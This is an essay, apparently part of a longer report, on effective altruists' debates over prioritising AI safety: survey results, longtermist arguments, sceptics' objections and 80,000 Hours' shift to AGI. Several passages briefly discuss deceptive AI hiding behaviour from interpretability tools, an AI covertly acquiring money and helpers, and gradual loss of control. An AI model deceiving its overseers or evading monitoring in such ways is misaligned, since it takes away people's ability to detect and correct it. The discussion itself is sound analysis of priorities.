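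The prices are most useful where they can be compared with a known cost. According to a commenter who knew MATS's finances, adding one person to a MATS cohort cost $20,000 to $25,000, while the blogger's rounded figure for a researcher's value was $100,000. On its face, this makes training researchers a bargain. Another commenter objected that the next person admitted is worse than the average graduate, and that others have already paid for much of that person's preparation. The first commenter stood by the estimate, replying that mentors choose people by such different criteria that applicants can't be put in a single ranking. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the earlier preparation, so the true return is probably lower.

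The results changed little when the blogger separated respondents by policy or technical experience, or when he gave more weight to those he trusted. But individual estimates varied widely, and many respondents said they were very unsure. The survey is more useful for finding out what someone would have to believe to favour policy over research than for deciding between the two.

### The 2026 polls on alignment controversies

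The most recent questions about tractability come from CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In June 2026, its *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked EA Forum users whether they agreed that research into the suffering of digital minds is "sufficiently tractable to work on".

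Tristan Katz, one of the voters, said no, arguing that there is no reliable way to test an AI system for consciousness and that enough people were already working on the problem that more would add little. Toby Tremlett mildly agreed that research was tractable but hadn't seen any compelling ways to act on it. Dawn Drescher worried that such work could backfire and wasn't sure whether that counted as low tractability. Tidmarsh replied that the organisers thought it did. A "disagree" vote could therefore mean either that the voter expected research to achieve nothing or that they thought it might do harm.

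Another statement was that researchers underrate aligning AI to specific values relative to control, which means keeping AI systems in check even if their goals are wrong. Max Clarke called control a waste of time. Drescher considered it easier and safer than alignment but less reliable, and preferred it to an incomplete alignment solution that might backfire. Drescher saw control as a stopgap that could gain a few years, so the two disagree partly about the purpose of the work, since a stopgap can be highly tractable without solving the problem.

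For the July round, Brazilek and colleagues defined "at the margin" as where the next dollar is best spent, which removes much of the ambiguity in the Summit's question. The community cast 1,444 votes over 15 polls, and 14 researchers separately answered all but one of the questions. Scores ran from −5 for strong disagreement to +5 for strong agreement.

Two of the statements concerned s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The community rejected the claim that work on s-risks is on track, with an average of −2.0 and only 3 of 73 voters agreeing. It also rejected the claim that s-risk work is more important at the margin than work on existential risk (−1.2). Most of these voters evidently don't think a field should get additional resources just because it is behind. Alignment researchers who consider their own field off track could hold the same view.

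The panel of 14 researchers disagreed with the community about where the next dollar should go, favouring s-risk work with an average score of +1.2. But a commenter on CaML's report pointed out that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, and that at least two more focused on suffering. If those seven averaged +4 and the others −1.6, the panel would average +1.2. CaML accepted that its panel was unusually focused on s-risks. The answers also varied so much that another panel of 14, chosen the same way, could easily have averaged zero.

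EA Forum regular Vasco Grilo declined to vote in the July polls, saying that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the terms were defined, and that he would put very little weight on the results. Unsure voters may also have chosen the middle of the scale, where they can't be distinguished from voters with firm but moderate views. These problems make small differences between averages meaningless, though only widespread confusion could have reduced a majority to 3 out of 73.

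In the July results, 84% of community voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which are among the alignment researchers' favourite kinds of work. The panel was almost evenly divided (+0.4), and one member thought this would happen only if developers trained their systems under strong pressure to evade the tools, or gave them a lot of control over training. Even if the community majority is right, interpretability could still be worth funding, since it may catch faults in systems that aren't trying to hide them. But a donor worried mainly about deceptive AI would have reason to doubt that the most popular research is the most useful.

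## Reasons for and against putting AI first

A donor can believe that AI safety researchers are making progress and still prefer to buy malaria nets. Putting AI first also requires a view about how much is at stake compared with other problems. Effective altruists have made two arguments that the stakes justify this priority, one counting everyone who might ever live and the other counting only people alive today.

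### Counting future people

The longtermist argument has four premises:

1. Future people matter morally, and there may be far more of them than there are people today.
2. AI could well cause an existential catastrophe, which would cost those people nearly everything.
3. Extra safety work can lower the chance of that happening.
4. The next dollar or career does more good there than on any other problem, including pandemics and nuclear war.

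Suppose 8 billion people are alive now and another trillion could live in the future (an invented figure). Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million present lives and 10 billion future ones. Counting future people makes the work about 126 times as valuable, so a longtermist can put AI first even if safety work is expensive and likely to fail.

Some people reject the moral part of the first premise because they think someone who never exists can't miss anything. They may still think extinction would be terrible for the people it kills, but they wouldn't count a trillion future lives as part of the loss. Longtermists needn't put future people above everything else, though. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, distinguishes longtermism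 from "strong" longtermism, the view that the long-term future is the overriding priority. He prefers to promote the weaker view because he is more confident in it and thinks the two mostly support the same actions on the current margin.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* adds the practical objection that consequences over billions of years are extremely hard to predict, as people accept in nearly every debate except the one about AI. Longtermists can reply that extinction is an exception, since its main long-term effect is that nobody is left. That reply is weaker for permanent disempowerment, because a world run by AI might turn out well or badly.

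The size of the future is uncertain too. If other dangers posed a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and about 130 billion people would be born at today's rate. That is 16 times the present population, but far less than a trillion.

The second premise depends on risk estimates, and the surveys' medians run from under 1% to 30%. Even someone who accepts a high estimate has to decide how to weigh small chances of large benefits. Suppose $5 million could either almost certainly save about 1,000 people from malaria or buy a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing human extinction. The second option saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, and vastly more if future people count, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the expected total, would still choose it, while a donor who wants a good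 chance of helping someone would fund malaria prevention.

Critics have also challenged the fourth premise. In 2024, JWS wrote in *JWS's Quick takes*, a series of short EA Forum posts, that effective altruists had neither argued enough for AI's overwhelming importance nor scrutinised the claim enough. JWS also thought AI safety was no longer neglected within the movement. Ben Millwood replied that whether it is neglected depends on how much attention it deserves, and that if it deserves as much as climate change, it would still be neglected even if every effective altruist worked on it. Millwood seems right, because the value of another dollar depends on how much the whole world is spending.

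### Counting only people alive today

The other argument does not depend on the premise about future people. In the post that MacAskill was commenting on, Alexander argues that talking about future generations is an inefficient way to make people worry about AI when it could soon kill them and everyone they know. He thinks the same is true of pandemics and nuclear weapons. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, a LessWrong user who chose the pseudonym to make this point, said that if they died young, AI would be the most likely cause.

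If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected death toll is 400 million, which makes the problem important on almost any moral view. Whether AI should come first also depends on how much people can reduce the risk with a given amount of money or work.

According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it cost less than $234 billion. That figure matches saving 1% of 7.8 billion people at $3,000 each. According to the same passage, another percentage point might cost over $100 billion and be only a fifth as cost-effective as those charities. A reader noticed that this can't be right, since by the first calculation a percentage point at $100 billion would be more than twice as cost-effective as the charities.

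The arithmetic is easy to fix, but nobody knows how much it costs to reduce existential risk by a percentage point. The post roughly estimates that, counting only current lives, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as work on near-term causes. On that estimate, putting existential risk far ahead requires either counting future people or making debatable claims about tractability and the moral weight of animals.

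The estimate came up again in 2025, in comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement that it would concentrate on AGI. One commenter used it to argue that existential risk is the top cause only if one accepts longtermism. Another replied that campaigning for a pause in AI development was orders of magnitude more cost-effective than the work in the estimate. If so, the benefit to people alive today would be enough to make existential risk the top cause, but the case would depend entirely on how likely campaigners are to get a pause and how much safer it would make people.

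Counting only present people can also be a reason to speed AI up. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* favours faster AI largely because of the medical advances and prosperity it could bring to billions of people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the population. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many present lives as it lost. If AI could prevent only a tenth of them, a cut of 0.07 points would be enough. If a trillion future people were also counted, a cut of 0.006 points would justify even the larger loss.

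The two arguments therefore agree about safety research that doesn't slow AI down, but they can disagree sharply about a pause.

The argument from present lives is also of limited use in persuading people who already work on another serious problem. A commenter on *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* imagined telling an animal advocate that extinction is important and neglected, and the advocate replying that factory farming is too. Another thought that some such people should carry on with their work. Choosing between the two causes requires a detailed comparison, which is hard to make without moral philosophy.

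### Beliefs that go with high ratings for AI

The 2022 EA Survey was the first to ask respondents about several of the ideas behind these arguments.

| Idea | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% |
| Very long-term effects are the most important consideration in doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I am then more likely to have no impact | 37% | 41% |
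| Most expected future value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |
| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

Most respondents accepted long shots in general, but slightly more rejected risk neutrality than endorsed it when the question spelled out its downside. A person can consistently support some long shots while refusing to base every decision on tiny probabilities.

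People who agreed with any of the first four ideas tended to agree with the other three, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.47. They also tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty and climate change lower, according to Elsey and Moss. Agreement with the four ideas was much less related to ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. The pattern was similar in 2024, when people who rated AI risk highly were also more likely to disagree with deferring to mainstream experts.

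These relationships leave a lot unexplained. In 2022, agreement with the statement about the long-term future correlated at 0.46 with the strength of people's preference for longtermist over neartermist causes, so it accounted for about 21% of the variation in that preference.

People may accept longtermism first and then conclude that AI matters most, or they may start worrying about AI, join a community that shares the worry, and adopt its philosophy afterwards. Something else, such as involvement in the movement, could also lead people to both views, since highly engaged respondents were more likely to hold the first four ideas and to rate AI highly.

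For example, a survey might cover 100 highly engaged people, of whom 60 are longtermists and 60 put AI first, and 100 less engaged people, of whom 30 are longtermists and 30 put AI first. If longtermists within each group are no more likely than the others to put AI first, then across both groups 50% of longtermists would put AI first, compared with 41% of the rest. The combined results would show a correlation even though neither belief influences the other.

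The team could learn more from the roughly 730 people whose 2022 and 2024 responses it matched, because both surveys included the questions about ideas. If longtermists' ratings for AI rose most after 2022, that would suggest that longtermism came before the high ratings. If people who already rated AI highly became more longtermist, that would suggest the reverse.

Growing support for longtermism is unlikely to explain the recent rise in AI's average rating. Between the two surveys, as that rating rose, average agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

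### Whether AI risk is a longtermist cause

When Elsey and Moss published the 2022 results, JWS objected to their grouping of AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk as "longtermist" causes. JWS argued that longtermism is a reason for working on a cause, and that people can have other reasons. Many people who work on AI risk, for example, expect AGI soon. Someone who cares only about people alive today can want to prevent nuclear war, and a longtermist can support economic growth in poor countries because its benefits compound. JWS worried that the labels would deepen divisions in the movement, and suspected that many objections to longtermism are really objections to prioritising AI.

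Moss agreed that people support these causes for different reasons, but defended the labels as established shorthand for causes that tend to attract the same supporters. He thought the difference between the two camps had more to do with evidence than with time. Being comfortable with low-probability, high-impact work predicted people's preferences about as well as longtermism did. JWS mentioned alternative labels, including Laura Duffy's "Empirical EA" and "Reason-driven EA", which fit Moss's explanation better than the labels he defended.

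When a reader raised the matter again after the 2024 survey, the team pointed to how often people who support AI safety also support longtermism. That correlation doesn't show that supporters of AI safety would rate it lower if they stopped caring about the distant future. Those who expect AGI within a decade might still rate it as highly.

### The sceptics' reasons

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted that AGI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought the movement overrated AI safety. He advertised for people with such doubts on Facebook, Slack and Reddit, and didn't count how often each argument came up, so the interviews can't show how common each argument is. He also left out general objections to longtermism. About 60% of the interviewees had spent at most 50 hours on the subject, though 45% worked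 with AI at least a little.

Several respondents doubted that AGI was near. One thought that general intelligence required more than learning statistical patterns, and that researchers didn't know what was missing. On this view, better language models were not evidence that AGI was close. A translator had heard for decades that machines would soon take over the job, but was still correcting their mistakes.

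Some of these doubts are now out of date. An interviewee who worked in medicine thought a computer would never give a useful answer to a complex, nuanced question, but AI systems now do this routinely. The argument that AI is missing some ingredient is harder to test, because its supporters can accept each new ability and still say that something else is missing.

Other interviewees doubted that a very intelligent AI would be very powerful. One argued that humans owe their power to millions of people working together, so a single superintelligence would face a whole civilisation. Others thought that the world was too chaotic for anyone to steer, or that an AI would need money, chips and human helpers that it couldn't get without arousing suspicion. These arguments are stronger against one AI acting alone and in secret than against a gradual loss of control, in which people willingly hand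 over money and responsibility.

Some of the interviewees thought developers could easily build in limits, keep a person in charge or switch the system off. Others thought alignment was impossible because human goals conflict and keep changing. Either belief can lead someone to oppose more spending on alignment research.

One sceptic listed what they would have to believe before taking the threat seriously. There must be a point after which humanity can no longer save itself, and people must be unable to detect it until they have passed it. They must not have passed it already, action today must make reaching it less likely, and people must be able to work out which action to take.

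If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. But the argument for AI safety doesn't depend on all of them. Preparing for a danger can be worthwhile even if people will see it coming, especially if the preparation takes years.

Some interviewees agreed that AI posed a risk but disagreed with the movement's response. Several thought the field already had enough talented people. Another argued that small research institutes couldn't contribute much without access to the big AI companies' internal models, so donors should try to influence those companies instead. One compared the case for AI safety to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. One asked why people who took the danger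 so seriously weren't discussing a total ban on AI development. Effective altruists have since discussed and voted on such a ban.

Interviewees were also suspicious of the people making the case for putting AI first. They noticed that AI researchers were calling their own speciality the most important problem in the world, that working on it brought status, and that many of the arguments came from a few thinkers such as Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Agreement is weaker evidence when people learned the arguments from the same few writers, though none of this makes the arguments wrong.

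Trötzmüller, who had studied AI safety for about 150 hours, found only a few of the arguments convincing and didn't change his view much. A commenter suggested that interviews with people who knew the subject better would have produced stronger objections.

Some sceptics have since become more specific. *Invitation for bets* offers small bets, payable to charity, against any significant near-term automation of work by language models. The offer was renewed in July 2026. A bet like this is a much better test than a general complaint about hype, provided both sides can agree on what "significant" means.

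In 2026, a commenter on the EA Forum argued that AI safety deserves top priority only if the estimated probability of disaster falls within a "credence window". If the risk is very small, other problems matter more. If disaster is nearly certain, improving lives in the time that remains would do at least as much good as working on AI safety. The commenter thought the window might be reasonably wide, but not wide enough to justify abandoning all other causes.

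The upper end of this window depends on tractability, not on the size of the risk. Cutting the risk from 90% to 80% saves as many lives in expectation as cutting it from 10% to zero. Someone who expects disaster should therefore give up on AI safety only if they also think almost nothing will help.

### Whether AI crowds out other causes

Many supporters of other causes accept that AI risk is serious but complain about how the focus on it has affected the movement. They may mean that other causes have lost money or attention, or that people with careers in other areas get less help, and the evidence differs for each of these claims.

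In Rethink Priorities' community health survey, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024, about 49 people complained of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. They were 16% of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction and 12% of everyone who took part. Most of them also complained about the choice of causes, so the two groups can't be added together. *Updates on community health survey results* reports similar percentages for complaints about leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%) and scandals (18%).

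Respondents to the supplement to the 2022 EA Survey were asked whether they would still have got involved in effective altruism if it had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Elsey and Moss report that 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have.

So a movement that drops a cause could lose many future members. But the question was about whichever cause each person had cared about, so the 31.5% is not an estimate of how many people an AI-only movement would put off. Someone who joined because of AI, for example, might have stayed away from a movement devoted to malaria. People are also poor judges of what they would have done.

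The complaint about careers appeared in a comment on a March 2026 post by Matt Reardon, a former 80,000 Hours adviser who wanted to revive the movement's local communities. The commenter, who worked outside AI safety, wrote that people like them gained less from the movement, professionally and socially, than they had in 2022. Many had spent years building careers on its earlier advice and weren't going to start again. The commenter added that they met few people at its conferences who could help with their work, so a global health specialist might do better to attend a global health conference.

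The commenter also wrote that funding for other causes had dried up. Another commenter disputed this, noting that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it was already giving GiveWell for 2026, and that a job board for high-impact careers had listed 148 posts in four days, only ten of them explicitly in AI safety. The first commenter agreed about large organisations, but said that individuals could find far fewer grants and fellowships than five years earlier. Both could be right, since a funder can give more in total while making it harder for one person with a new idea to apply.

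Laing (2026), in *GHD discussion here is slowly dying*, reported that global health still made up about one in 20 posts on the EA Forum, but each post attracted about two comments, down from more than six in late 2022. Laing, a regular on the forum, wasn't sure why. The shift towards AI was one possibility, but discussion had also moved to newsletters and into organisations such as GiveWell. Vasco Grilo suspected that comments per post hadn't fallen much across the whole forum, in which case the decline would be particular to global health.

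A commenter on the forum had heard that global health received about 10% of Coefficient Giving's budget. Michael Townsend replied that the organization spent $400 million on global health and wellbeing in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion. Global health clearly makes up a much smaller share of the forum's discussion than it once did, but the evidence that its funding has moved to AI is much weaker.

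Money may still affect which causes people favour. A commenter on Elsey and Moss's results pointed out that most of the funding for building the movement went to longtermist work, and thought it impressive that global health did so well in the surveys despite this. Moss agreed that funding and influence affect each other, but expected the effect of extra money to diminish quickly. He thought that prominent members' opinions also mattered, in part regardless of what they funded.

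### The case for the shift

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, posted on the EA Forum in March 2025, it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make AGI go well. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were settled. The version on its own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), calls AGI plausible "within the next decade", a weaker claim about urgency.

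The organisation acknowledged that it would do little or no research on careers in other fields and that this would make those fields more neglected. It kept its old articles online, continued to list jobs in those fields but with a higher bar for inclusion, and referred readers to groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

A critic in the comments would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI. The critic argued that newer groups couldn't quickly replace the trust and audience 80,000 Hours had built over 13 years, and that a world about to develop AGI would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics more than ever. A member of the team replied that they had considered a separate website and might still create one. But the current site didn't reflect how urgent they thought the problem was, and they had to decide how to use their existing staff. Work on nuclear and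 biological risks would still qualify if it helped AI go well.

This answers the charge that 80,000 Hours had forgotten about other dangers. It is less convincing to someone who thinks AGI is decades away, because other causes lose out immediately while the benefit depends on a forecast. The EA Forum user untanglerfish therefore suggested a public commitment to return to a broad focus if investment in AI or progress on some benchmark fell below a stated level by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that its plan was failing but would need fairly strong reasons to change course.

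Other critics accused it of declaring the search for the best cause over. Arden Koehler answered that organisations trying to do good have always had to aim at some intermediate goal. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* adds that nobody reliably knows which AI projects help, so the field needs people who keep questioning their own plans.

MacAskill (2025) accepts part of the complaint in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, writing that AI safety seems to be taking over effective altruism in places, with AI safety groups displacing EA groups on many campuses. But he rejects both letting the movement fade away and returning to its original causes. He wants it to help society through the arrival of AGI much more broadly, including by working on the welfare of AI systems, people using AI to seize power, and who governs space. He suggests that perhaps 15% of members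 work mainly on causes outside the traditional list for now, rising to 30% or more, while others continue with global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

His main reason is that the newer fields are more neglected. Technical safety researchers already have training programmes, and some employers pay them around $1 million a year including shares, while there are almost no ways to enter the newer fields. He therefore thinks someone who enters one of those fields will usually do more good than one more safety researcher. He admits that this argument will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because preventing it would then matter more than almost anything else.

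MacAskill also thinks predictions about AGI should affect work on every cause, and that it is a mistake to treat AI as one cause competing with the rest. A development specialist, for example, might ask how the poorest people could share in the gains from AGI. This approach would give members outside AI safety a reason to stay involved, but only if they accept the predictions. MacAskill himself sees a reasonable chance that AI won't surpass humans within ten years, and describes his current focus as a plan for the next five.
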